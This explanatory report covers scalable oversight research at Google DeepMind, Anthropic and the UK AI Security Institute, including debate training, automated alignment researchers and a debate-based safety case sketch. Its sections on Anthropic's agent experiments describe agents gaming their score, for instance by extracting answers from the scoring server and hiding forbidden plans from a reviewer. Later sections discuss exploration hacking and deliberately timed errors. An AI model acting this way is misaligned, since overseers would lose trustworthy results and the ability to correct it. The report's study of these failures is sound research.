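Shah thinks companies find it harder to put safety ideas into practice than to come up with them. He told Wiblin that Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, including speed, languages and following instructions, and that a safety change can unexpectedly damage any of them. The company can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time. He advises outsiders to see AI companies as apathetic rather than adversarial, and to bring them proposals that spell out what to do and why it will not harm the product.

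Critics of AI companies think the bottleneck is how much their leaders are willing to give up for safety. The two views are partly compatible, because the number of safety changes a company can make depends on its engineers, its compute and how long it will delay a release, and leaders decide all of these. Kahn's sources said OpenAI executives refused compute to researchers who knew how they wanted to use it. Farquhar and Shah report significant support from leaders and substantial compute at Google DeepMind, but they were writing to attract applicants and gave no figures.

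Shah's account fits monitoring better than amplified oversight. Engineers broadly know how to build monitors, and the difficulty is adding them to a complicated product. With amplified oversight, nobody yet knows how to keep a critic from fooling a judge when there is no known correct answer to check against. Shah told 80,000 Hours that his original worry was about overseeing models whose arguments people struggle to follow, and that success with current models is little evidence about this. He does not expect work on the problem to fall behind, because he thinks AI will speed up alignment research about as much as capability research, so long as companies are willing to devote the compute.

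Debate training needed more steps than ordinary training to reach its best result, partly because half of each batch went to training the critic. It gained two points and avoided a decline in accuracy that the researchers could see only because they had the correct answers. On a hard-to-judge task, ordinary training would show steadily rising rewards and seem to work better with less compute, so a lab's leaders would have to spend extra compute to prevent a failure that their own measurements did not show.

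## What has Anthropic put into scalable oversight, and what has it got back?

Jan Leike joined Anthropic by the end of May 2024, less than two weeks after he publicly explained why he was leaving OpenAI. He wrote on X that he was joining to "continue the superalignment mission" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). His new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research, roughly the programme OpenAI had just broken up.

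Anthropic already had people working on scalable oversight. Its researchers had written most of the 2022 paper by Bowman and colleagues, and in April 2024 the company cited that paper and another on debate between language models in a job advertisement, *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, to show applicants what the team did. Data Phoenix expected the researchers already working on scalable oversight to report to Leike, and Leike to report to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, so the new team was partly an existing group under a new manager.

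Some of Leike's former colleagues followed him to Anthropic. Collin Burns, the first author of OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper, mentors in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, another of its authors, works on Anthropic's automated research. Counting Leike, three of the paper's twelve authors have moved to Anthropic.

By March 2025 Leike was co-leading Anthropic's Alignment Science team. On his homepage, he described the problem he wanted to solve as getting AI systems to follow human intent on tasks that people find hard to evaluate directly. Like his team at OpenAI, the Anthropic team was trying to align an automated alignment researcher, though its list of topics now included resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules).

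### First on the list

In January 2026, Anthropic's advertisement for a San Francisco job, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, listed seven topics the team was focusing on. Scalable oversight came first, followed by AI control, stress-testing, automated alignment research, alignment assessments, safeguards and model welfare. The sample projects included experiments on debate. The advertisement listed the same topics in the same order in March and on 30 June, by which time Anthropic had shortened the job's title to *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment*.

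The unchanged order is weak evidence of an unchanged priority, because Anthropic had probably left most of the advertisement alone for a year. The June version still directed applicants to safety and welfare assessments of Claude 4, a generation of models from May 2025. In London, where Anthropic was hiring only "opportunistically", it wanted people for AI control and stress-testing and did not list scalable oversight. Anthropic's web page introducing its alignment team has two headings, "Alignment training" and "Evaluation and oversight", and the phrase "scalable oversight" appears under neither. The oversight described there consists of testing models and building safety structures around them, which is closer to monitoring than to debate. Anthropic still uses the phrase in recruitment, and its 2026 call for fellows to start in January 2027 again listed scalable oversight first among the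 research areas.

In January 2025, Anthropic explained what it means by scalable oversight in *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a list for outside researchers. It warned that the list did not describe what its team was actively working on. Many of the entries were work Anthropic wanted done but lacked the resources to do itself.

According to the recommendations, feedback on very hard tasks can go wrong because experts disagree, because good feedback is too expensive, or because the people giving it make systematic mistakes. Anthropic considers systematic mistakes the hardest case and compares the model to a student taking tests written by a less intelligent teacher. The student can learn to give answers it knows are wrong but that get high marks. In the document's notation, *R* is the reward the overseer gives and *R\** is the reward a perfect overseer would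 give. For example, if reviewers of research summaries always add a small bonus for a clean, positive result, *R* − *R\** is that bonus. If the model can predict the bonus, training on *R* will teach it to write clean, positive summaries whatever the experiments showed.

Anthropic suggested using AI assistants to improve *R* or relying on good generalisation, the same two options that Bowkis and colleagues later described. It also suggested looking for an identifiable sign of honesty in a model's answers or internal activity, so that people could tell whether the model believed its answer even if they could not check the answer themselves.

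Little of this shows up in what the team has published since. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists 56 posts from January 2025 to July 2026. Only about three of them report research on getting good work from a model without reliable supervision: an algorithm for drawing out a model's skills without any labels (June 2025), stress tests of such methods (March 2026), and an experiment with automated researchers (April 2026). Much of the rest covers auditing, monitoring and the study of misbehaving models. The count is rough because it depends on which posts qualify as this kind of research and misses papers that appeared elsewhere. It would also miss failed work, including one long project by the team.

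Anthropic has made no known public commitment of compute or staff to scalable oversight, so outsiders have no figure like OpenAI's 20% to hold it to. The clearest figures are for its fellowship, which pays people from outside the company to do safety research under Anthropic staff. The fellowship began with a pilot for 10 to 15 people, announced in December 2024, and more than 200 have now taken part. For the groups starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered $3,850 a week for four months and about $15,000 a month for compute, or roughly $125,000 per fellow. If all 200 had received these terms, the total would be about $25 million, compared with the $10 million that OpenAI and Eric Schmidt offered in grants. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of the money went to scalable oversight, which is one of the fellowship's several research areas. Fellows work mainly with open models and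 public interfaces, but they have more contact with the company than OpenAI's grantees did, since over 40% of earlier fellows received full-time job offers.

### A year on hard-to-judge tasks

Early in 2026, in an essay called *Alignment is not solved*, Leike wrote that he was more optimistic than he had ever been. Simple changes to training had made Anthropic's newer models behave much better than their predecessors in automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving. But he called this alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Once they cannot, he expected the work to feel like improving a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust.

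Leike wrote that the team had not made much progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear test of success, although its scalable oversight research had concentrated on them "for a good chunk of 2025". He did not describe the experiments or give any scores.

He also did not know why they had failed. His best guess was that the hard-to-judge tasks for which the team had labels do not benefit from reasoning. Critics and debate help a judge by supplying reasons, for example by pointing to the faulty step in a proof. They may not help a judge decide which of two paragraphs reads better, if people decide this by impression and thinking longer does not make them more accurate.

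If the guess is right, the methods failed partly because of the tasks used to test them. Choosing a research direction probably does benefit from reasoning, but nobody has a large set of research directions marked right or wrong, so the team had to experiment on whatever fuzzy tasks came with labels. The same methods might work on the tasks that matter, but researchers would have no easy way of finding out. The guess is also convenient for people who want their methods to work. It is at least consistent with the August 2026 debate experiment at Google DeepMind, where debate training helped on mathematics, a subject in which reasoning obviously helps.

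This looks like a serious setback for Leike's plan because alignment research is itself hard to judge, but he thinks it may not be one. His argument has several parts, and some could be wrong even if others are right.

He starts by arguing that people only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well, rather than align a superintelligence directly. Such a model would work at a human level in the researchers' own field, so they could read and understand its work. If people could eventually have worked out how to align superintelligence, a model of equal ability could too.

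He then says that researchers can already score much alignment research. They can measure weak-to-strong methods by performance gap recovered (PGR), production models by automated audits, and safeguards by automated attacks. For other topics, they could write a detailed marking scheme, let the AI optimise against it, and keep tightening it until the AI could earn marks only by producing something interesting.

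Where judgement is unavoidable, he proposes two ways to rely on it less. Researchers could train models on examples of good research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Or they could let models try many ideas, most of them poor, then filter the results and have the models replicate the interesting ones many times.

Finally, he argues that automating engineering alone would be a large gain. Claude was already writing almost all of the team's research code and reading most of its transcripts, and since Claude 3.7 Sonnet it had been passing the alignment team's brainstorming interview. In an informal poll in late 2025, the company's alignment managers were willing to give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. He writes that decisions that rely on taste take up only a very small fraction of the team's research time.

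That last point is a stronger argument about speed than about safety. If people spend 5% of their time deciding what to do and AI takes over everything else, the team can work at most twenty times faster. That is a large gain, though well short of the hundredfold or thousandfold gain Leike hoped for in 2023. But the share of time people spend on these decisions is not a measure of how much depends on them, and if the team misjudges what its results mean, working faster will only lead it to the wrong conclusion sooner.

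The marking-scheme proposal also brings back the problem from the 2025 recommendations. A scheme is a reward *R*, and its writers have to notice when the AI has found a way to score well without doing good work, which they can do as long as they understand the research better than the AI does. Leike's argument therefore depends most on his claim that people will be able to read and judge what a human-level automated researcher produces.

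### Errors that every copy shares

A reader's comment under *Alignment is not solved* disputes this claim for a different reason. The commenter also expects AI to speed up alignment research soon and grants that models may, on average, pass a reasonable bar for research taste, but argues that they would all make the same mistakes.

On this view, human science can be trusted because its errors are independent. Individual scientists often have poor judgement, but different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another's work. If ten independent reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing a certain flaw, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. Ten copies of one model with the same blind spots would catch or miss the flaw together, so the chance that all ten miss it would still be 20%. A field that relies on one model or a few closely related ones loses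 most of the protection that a second opinion normally gives.

The commenter adds that judgement cannot be separated from the rest of the work, since an AI that writes the code for an experiment also decides what to plot and which patterns are worth reporting. Leike's remedies depend on people finding and checking the judgement calls, but a single program may contain dozens. The commenter also expects these mistakes to become more common, because models now learn what a clear explanation looks like from a great deal of human writing. As they move beyond what people have written about, their judgement will depend more on training against human preferences, which is less reliable.

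This objection applies most strongly to replicating results. Repeating an experiment shows whether a result was a fluke, but not whether the experiment measured the right thing, and a second copy of the model that designed it is likely to find the design sensible too. Filtering a large number of findings has the same weakness if copies of the model do the filtering.

Leike would presumably reply that people provide the independent check, but they can do so only for the work they read. In his 2023 interview with Filan, he pointed out that an automated workforce equal to millions of people would produce far more than anyone could read. The commenter gave no measurements of how often copies of a model share an error of judgement, and human researchers have common blind spots too, so the size of the problem is unknown.

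### Nine agents and one score

In April 2026 Anthropic tested automated research on a problem with a clear score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike and Kirchner, gave a team of AI agents the weak-to-strong task that OpenAI's Superalignment team posed in 2023. Part of the work was a fellowship project.

The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one four billion, both small enough for a training run to take under two hours. The main test was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had recovered the least of the performance gap. The other two tests were to judge whether a mathematical answer or a piece of code was correct. For a human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. Their best result was a PGR of 0.23.

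The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each wrote code and trained models in a separate workspace, called a sandbox. They shared a forum for findings and a store for code. A separate server scored their predictions on the test questions as often as they submitted them. The researchers removed the correct answers from the sandboxes. They gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight than others, and no further instructions.

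After five days and 800 hours of combined work, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97, almost matching the result of training on the correct answers. This cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.75, used the strong model's internal activity to group similar examples. If the weak model had labelled an example differently from its neighbours, the label was probably wrong, so the method dropped the least plausible half of the examples and trained on the rest. Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated when the weak model tended to make mistakes and combined this with the strong model's predictions before training to correct the labels. It trained the strong model on the corrected labels, then used the improved model to correct them again.

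How the researchers set up the agents made a large difference. Without different starting points, all nine soon settled on a few similar ideas, such as having the strong model learn from its own predictions, and their final score was almost three times the human baseline instead of more than four. The agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed procedure (propose ideas, plan, write code, and so on), because they rushed into full experiments without first running a small test of whether an idea could work. The convergence bears on the commenter's objection, although it concerns ideas and not errors. It shows that nine copies of a model don't work independently unless somebody makes them differ, and here people supplied the vague starting points that did so.

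The human researchers' score is only loosely comparable with the agents'. The two researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. If the researchers worked eight hours a day, they put in about 112 hours between them, a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also check their test score without limit, so their 0.97 partly reflects how well they fitted their methods to that test. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a tuning set.

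A fairer measure is how the methods did on data the agents had not used to develop them. The researchers applied two of the methods from the chat task to mathematics and code, changing only their settings. The better one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which Anthropic puts at double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics and did worse than the weak supervisor on code. It had relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

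Anthropic then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system and data on which replies people find helpful. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. In its summary, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, which would be the one that scored 0.97, but the full study identifies it as the label-correcting method that had scored 0.78. The test therefore shows that a method which recovered over three-quarters of the gap between two small models produced no measurable gain on a commercial one. It does not show that the best method fails in production.

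The researchers think this happened because the preferences they got from the untrained version of Sonnet 4 were too weak to correct many labels. The method needs the strong model to have useful preferences before training, and they had tested for these crudely, by making the model choose A or B in a single word. Letting it reason first might have helped, but they had not tried that. They also think the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with, and those features may be absent elsewhere.

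### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also cheated, in ways none of the researchers had predicted. In the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak supervisor. In the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also sorted the programs by which AI model had probably written them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones.

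Some tricks worked on any task. An agent could train the same method many times with different random starting values, keep the luckiest result, and use that model to train the next. Agents also extracted correct answers from the scoring server by submitting a full set of predictions, changing one, and submitting again. If the score went up, the new answer was right. They used this method to find the answers to the five questions they were least sure of.

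Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. But when the researchers closed one loophole, the agents found another, and limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Some shortcuts also passed the usual test for overfitting, which uses harder or differently sourced questions, because the same pattern held there too. The researchers caught the cheating on a task with one number to optimise and a known set of right answers. A marking scheme for research without right answers, of the kind Leike proposes, would be easier to game, and the gaming would be harder to catch.

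The experiment still supports much of his argument. It shows that AI agents can do useful work on a well-defined alignment problem for little money, and that trying many ideas can partly make up for a lack of taste. Anthropic concludes that the bottleneck will shift from having ideas to evaluating them.

Anthropic also chose the problem because a solution could help with tasks that are hard to judge. If agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many subjects, researchers could use it to train the agents themselves on tasks where good labels are scarce, such as deciding the scope of a research project. The agents would learn from people's imperfect judgements but do better than those judgements. The agents haven't found such a method yet, given the mixed results on code and the failure on Sonnet 4. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say they can still understand the agents' ideas, and can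 check them in far less time than it would have taken to think of them. They expect this to change if developers reward only results, and suggest training the agents to explain themselves clearly.

### The August follow-up

In August Anthropic published a second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). It set agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, compliance with jailbreaks and concealment of uncertainty. Unlike in the first study, the agents did not work on scalable oversight.

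They chose these ten failures because public tests for them already exist, whereas they count scalable oversight among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise. Progress on the failures also depends mostly on researchers' time, because proposing, training and checking each fix is slow. They considered the work comparatively safe to automate because a test shows whether a fix works. Bowkis and colleagues had warned about automating research on tasks where flawed human judgement lets errors through.

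Leike had put scalable oversight among the measurable areas, citing PGR. The two statements are compatible, because researchers can compute PGR only on tasks that somebody can already grade, and scalable oversight is meant for tasks that nobody can grade yet.

For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a short paper describing its method before seeing any results, and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A monitor rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's behaviour. The score on each test was the share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one that the method closed. The final score was the geometric mean over three to five tests, which prevents an agent from neglecting a test. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one test and none on another scores zero,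 while an ordinary average would give it 45%.

The best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for flattery, and 96%, for reward hacking. The top method for every failure also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. However, the models followed detailed instructions less well after all ten treatments. Each drop was within the margin of error, but the check could only detect drops of about 11 to 13 points or more.

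The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. Chen and colleagues concede that the comparison was uneven, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their scores.

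Again the agents tended to choose similar methods. For flattery, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own unflattering answers, following one established paper. For power-seeking, 95% used a single family of techniques. This did no visible harm because a test showed which methods worked, but it would matter more without such a test.

The study found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods it reports came from these attempts. However, some agents had tried to hide from the reviewer that their plan was forbidden, and the figure counts only the cheating that Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed. The agents and the monitor that had approved their code also ran on Opus 4.8, so if it has a blind spot about what counts as cheating, only human readers would expose it. Chen and colleagues warn that an AI researcher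 more intent on its reward could manipulate the evaluation, and that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

In a last experiment, the researchers reversed the usual order and had a slightly weaker model align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, with only about 2,400 training examples, the early version reached 65% on automated audits of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model.

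This went much better than the attempt on Sonnet 4 in April, and it resembles the step in Leike's plan where each generation of models aligns the next. But the gap between the two models was tiny, with Sonnet 5 scoring 156 and Opus 4.8 scoring 158 on the researchers' index of general ability. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the final score came from the same audits Sonnet 5 had been optimising against. Most importantly, people can recognise the ten failures when they see them, unlike the hard-to-judge tasks on which Leike's team had made little progress in 2025.

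## What have government institutes contributed?

The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has written out the argument that a company would need before trusting a model trained by debate, identified the steps that nobody can yet support, and paid outside researchers to work on them. UK AISI does not build frontier models, so it cannot train a commercial product with debate or critics.

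UK AISI is part of the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to its *The Alignment Project*, the institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, but this figure covers all its work, including testing new models before release. Geoffrey Irving, who proposed debate in 2018 with Christiano and Amodei, left Google DeepMind to become a research director at UK AISI and later its chief scientist.

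### From a safety case to a list of problems

Developers would normally write safety cases for systems they have built. In May 2025 UK AISI proposed sketching safety cases for systems that do not exist yet, to find out which evidence is missing. Each gap becomes a separate problem that a specialist in complexity theory, game theory or cognitive science can work on without mastering the whole argument. The team thought existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many alignment theorists as the field then had.

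For example, asking how to make people judge debates well is too open-ended for a mathematician. The team's narrower version assumes that people are wrong on some small, unknown share of questions. The task is to design a debate that reports uncertainty whenever errors on those questions could reverse the result. This still requires an assumption about how often people are wrong, but nobody needs to know which questions they get wrong.

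One reader of the agenda did not expect debate to work but thought many of the subproblems would be useful anyway. This is an advantage of dividing up the work, since a model that can hold back during training is a problem for any training method. The reader also doubted that systematic human error could be made into a well-defined subproblem, because almost any error looks systematic once someone models it in enough detail. Dividing up the work helps only with problems that people can state precisely in advance.

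The team began with honesty, meaning whether a system gives truthful answers, because people could ask an honest system whether a plan might cause harm. A deceptive system could hide the information its overseers need. Honesty is also easier to define than good values. The team accepted that honesty would not be enough for automated alignment research, because an honest AI doing the research can still be mistaken.

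### Proofs about a finished training run

The theoretical part of the agenda consists of what the team calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process will produce a system with some stated property given enough resources, such as training time, model capacity and good human judgements. For debate, the proof might show that once neither debater can gain by playing differently, at least 99.9% of their answers are correct. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this kind of reasoning an argument from incentives.

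The team chose this approach because tests on today's models may reveal too little about future ones, and a complete mathematical proof that a particular model is safe is probably out of reach. But an asymptotic guarantee describes the end of an ideal training run, which a real run may never reach. The team therefore also wants evidence that training converges to the state the guarantee describes.

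The team worries most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. A debater might know a good counterargument but never use it, to hide it from people. Its scores would level off as if it had nothing left to learn, and the proof would not apply.

Even a successful guarantee usually leaves a small error rate. Learning theory treats the remaining errors as random, but an advanced system might choose when to make them. A developer therefore also has to show that the errors would be tolerable even if the system timed them to do the most harm.

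### The debate sketch, claim by claim

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to an imaginary company that uses a slightly superhuman model for its own AI research. One copy of the model answers staff questions and cannot run code. Another works as an agent in a data centre with no outside connection. Staff send the agent a question that would take a person one or two weeks to work on. After about twelve hours, it returns a document like a research paper, and staff reset the data centre. The main danger in the sketch is sabotage, such as fake data or a misleading experiment.

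The company would train the model by debate and keep training it the same way while it works. It would also train a checker to debate whether each finished paper contains false claims, run that debate several times, and use the paper only if it passed every time. To show that this is safe, the company would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the model to debate about as well as it can.
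2. Debating well means giving correct answers.
3. The model's error rate will not rise once it is in use.
4. The errors that remain cannot add up to a disaster.

The claim about training requires the model to have reached an approximate global equilibrium, a state in which neither debater could do noticeably better by playing differently. A proof that such debaters can exist with realistic amounts of compute would be part of the support. Buhl and colleagues expected the proof to come from prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues had not yet published. A developer could also support the claim by observing that extra training had stopped helping.

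The evidence that this plateau is the right one was much weaker. It consisted of a theorem about far simpler games, in which every option fits in a table. Buhl and colleagues considered exploration hacking the most likely way for training to stop in the wrong place, but called this "mostly a hunch" and left the evidence box blank. They did not know how to rule it out. One idea was to freeze one debater and keep training the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward hardly fell, that would be some evidence it had not been holding back.

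To support the claim that good debating means correct answers, Buhl and colleagues compared debate with a hypothetical procedure, *M*, that explores every argument and counterargument and has a judge assess each one. If each claim split into ten smaller ones, five levels deep, *M* would need 100,000 final judgements, while a debate would follow one path and need only one. The company would have to show that debate gives the same answers as *M* and that *M*'s answers are mostly true.

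A proof could cover the match with *M* if the protocol avoided obfuscated arguments. Whether *M*'s answers are true depends partly on the kind of question. Research taste may come from long experience that nobody can turn into a step-by-step argument. A dishonest debater might also use one word in two senses in different parts of an argument, which prover-estimator debate does not catch. Trial debates on questions with known answers could measure how often human judges are systematically wrong, but judges who do well in mathematics may do badly where nobody can check them. Buhl and colleagues expected good human judgement to be among the hardest things to secure. They also had no evidence that *M* met the stability condition of prover-estimator debate, so they left that box blank too. They thought this threatened usefulness more than safety, because the protocol returns no answer when the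 condition fails.

The debate training by Kenton and colleagues has since provided some support for this claim, although only on mathematics. The bluffing in their debates does not count against the claim, because the sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers.

Buhl and colleagues found it easiest to defend the claim that errors will not become more frequent in use. The company would keep running debates about the agent's actions and retrain it at regular intervals, so new kinds of work would become part of the training. It would mainly need to show that it had set this up properly. This only works if a few mistakes between updates do little harm.

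The claim about disaster depends on how often the agent takes bad actions and how many it would need to sabotage a paper without the checker noticing. If an agent took 1,000 actions in a run and 0.1% of them were bad, it would average one bad action per run. If sabotage took five bad actions and errors were independent, fewer than one run in 250 would reach five. But an agent that chose its errors could make five in one run and none in the next four, and still average 0.1%. Resetting the data centre is meant to prevent such coordination, but Buhl and colleagues admitted that copies of one model might coordinate without communicating. Experts would estimate the number of bad actions needed for sabotage by thinking through possible attacks, not by measuring it.

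Buhl and colleagues concluded that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". It also does not cover uses in which a single mistake could be catastrophic. They hoped that such a limited system could do the alignment research needed before anyone deployed a more dangerous one.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from engineering practice. In safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas AI researchers have mostly used it to justify deploying a finished model. The criticism is fair for companies, but it applies less to the debate sketch, which was written before the system exists and includes training during use. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) identifies a gap more relevant to the sketch, which is that a debater can follow the rules,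 answer honestly, and still disclose information in the transcript that it should have kept private.

The team's later work took up some of the gaps. One follow-up that Irving summarised concerns tasks with many acceptable answers. For example, a thousand programs may all do what the user asked, and a model with a hidden aim could repeatedly pick those that leave a weakness it could exploit. Debate about whether each program is correct would not reveal this, so the team wants a way to make the choice among good answers suitably random.

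### The Alignment Project

The team did not have enough people to solve all these problems itself. In July 2025 UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund of just over £15 million (roughly $20 million) for outside researchers. Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the field, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The two totals are not directly comparable, because the Alignment Project's grants could run for more than a year.

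UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reported in February 2026 that more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 proposals, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60, about one in thirteen of the applications. The winners came from eight countries and received grants of £50,000 to £1 million. If the whole £27 million then available went to these projects, the average grant was about £450,000.

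The fund had grown by £12 million since its launch, and OpenAI gave £5.6 million ($7.5 million) of that. Microsoft joined at the same time, but the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives no amount for it. If the other £6.4 million came from new backers, it came from Microsoft and at least four others, including an Australian government department. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS) had backed the fund from the start, also without published amounts. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists dedicated compute from AWS among the benefits for grant holders. Google DeepMind is not a listed backer, but one of its researchers, Sydney Levine, is an expert adviser to the fund.

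UK AISI's call for proposals covered far more than scalable oversight. UK AISI said that many of its alignment questions were about scalable oversight and debate because its staff had worked on those subjects, not because it thought them more important. Estimating the share of grants in this area therefore requires looking at the individual projects. A reasonable rule is to count a project if its main aim is to help people, or AI systems acting for them, judge work that people cannot check unaided.

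Announcements from the funders and grant holders describe eight projects in enough detail to apply this rule, and none clearly meets it. Two are borderline:

- LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Bengio also advises the fund.
- Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues are using the economics of incentives to study how to align and control AI, including how to encourage honesty when an AI's preferences are unknown.

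The other six deal with the mathematics of training, the statistics of rare failures, the safety of groups of AI agents, and related subjects. One of them, announced by the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Germany, pays five researchers for two years to study whether models can detect when they are being tested. A ninth project does meet the rule. The paper *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) acknowledges support from the fund.

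By this count, between one and three of the nine projects are about scalable oversight. If the same proportion held for all 60, the total would be between seven and twenty. The estimate is rough because the nine are a small, non-random sample. UK AISI chose three of them to show the fund's range, and the ninth is included only because its paper is about scalable oversight. The fund has clearly paid for work on scalable oversight, but probably through a minority of its grants.

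When the government announced the grants, it said a second round would open in summer 2026. In March, UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* still gave that date. By August the institute had changed its website to say it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason there.

Two people central to the work had left by then or have left since. Irving moved back to California for family reasons, as he explained in *Reflections on AISI*, and co-founded Resolution, a research non-profit. Alex Holness-Tofts, another co-founder, had led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*. Their departures may have contributed to the decision, but there is no direct evidence of this.

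Resolution's base grant is three times the size of the British fund, which is £27 million, or about $36 million. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (formerly Open Philanthropy) sets out a base of $108 million, with $52 million more if hiring goes well and Resolution needs the compute. Resolution says a small part of the budget will go to outside researchers.

The organisation intends to combine theory with experiments and automation. Some people think no such effort can succeed in time. In an August debate with Irving (transcribed in gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*), the long-standing AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond the reach of present human institutions. Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed. If Yudkowsky is right, dividing the problem among more researchers will not be enough, however good the list of subproblems is.

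### Are companies adding to their research or moving it out?

Companies that pay into a public fund may be adding to their own research, but they may also be leaving the hard, long-term questions to someone else. The best evidence is OpenAI's explanation of its grant, *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. The company argued that frontier labs are best placed to do research that needs the newest models and a lot of compute, and that independent researchers should explore conceptual, theoretical and speculative ideas, for which a lab often has no special advantage. Mia Glaese said the grant complemented the company's internal work.

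There are good reasons to take this at face value. Theorists do not need GPT-6, and outsiders are less likely to share a company's assumptions. OpenAI had no say in which projects won, so it could not have used the fund to replace a particular team. The sum is also small. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using $600 of AI a day, and at that rate $7.5 million would cover the AI use of about fifty researchers for a working year.

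But OpenAI also wrote that outside research would matter most if "today's dominant methods turn out not to scale". It had set up its Superalignment team to prepare for that possibility, but by 2026 its alignment teams were working largely on monitoring. The founders of Resolution argue that the labs' experimental approach neglects promising routes to alignment, especially theoretical ones. They are making the case for their own organisation, but their description fits OpenAI's published work.

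OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team 21 months before it announced the grant, so the British fund did not make the closure possible. The company had already moved away from much of this research when it contributed a modest amount to fund others doing it. The grant is better than nothing, but it does not replace a large programme with access to unreleased models.

The more generous reading fits Anthropic better. It backed the fund in July 2025, and that year Leike's team spent much of its scalable oversight effort on hard-to-judge tasks. Google DeepMind, which is not a backer, ran its own debate experiments, so a company can choose to study long-term questions in-house. Too little is public about Microsoft's and Amazon's own oversight research to tell which reading fits them.

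Quinn, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, called the £27 million a rounding error beside the trillions going into AI development. The comparison is a fair comment on the companies' priorities but a poor measure of what the money can achieve, since a mathematician working on a proof costs very little compared with a data centre. Grant holders' lack of access to frontier training runs is a larger limitation. Exploration hacking is a problem of how advanced models behave during training, and Buhl and colleagues strongly expected that solving it would take new techniques for looking inside the model. Grant holders can study this in small models, but only developers can check whether a solution works during a frontier training run.

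### Other governments' institutes

Very little is known about scalable oversight research at government institutes outside Britain. Of these, Canada's has the clearest record. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four projects that the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme is funding as part of the Alignment Project. Each receives $165,000 for a year, with a possible second year, as well as compute and expert support.

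None of the four is directly about scalable oversight, but two could help fill gaps in the debate sketch. Linglong Kong at the University of Alberta is studying whether corrective training after deployment can be trusted as a safety mechanism, and the sketch relies on such training to keep errors rare. Bei Jiang, at the same university, is working on ways to estimate failure rates so low that ordinary tests would never find a failure. A company would need such an estimate to defend any claim about ε.

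Australia's AI Safety Institute backs the fund, but the British announcements do not describe any oversight research of its own. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does not back the fund, though it could still do oversight research internally or pay for it in other ways. American public money does reach the field through the National Science Foundation, which funds university research and also supported *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*.

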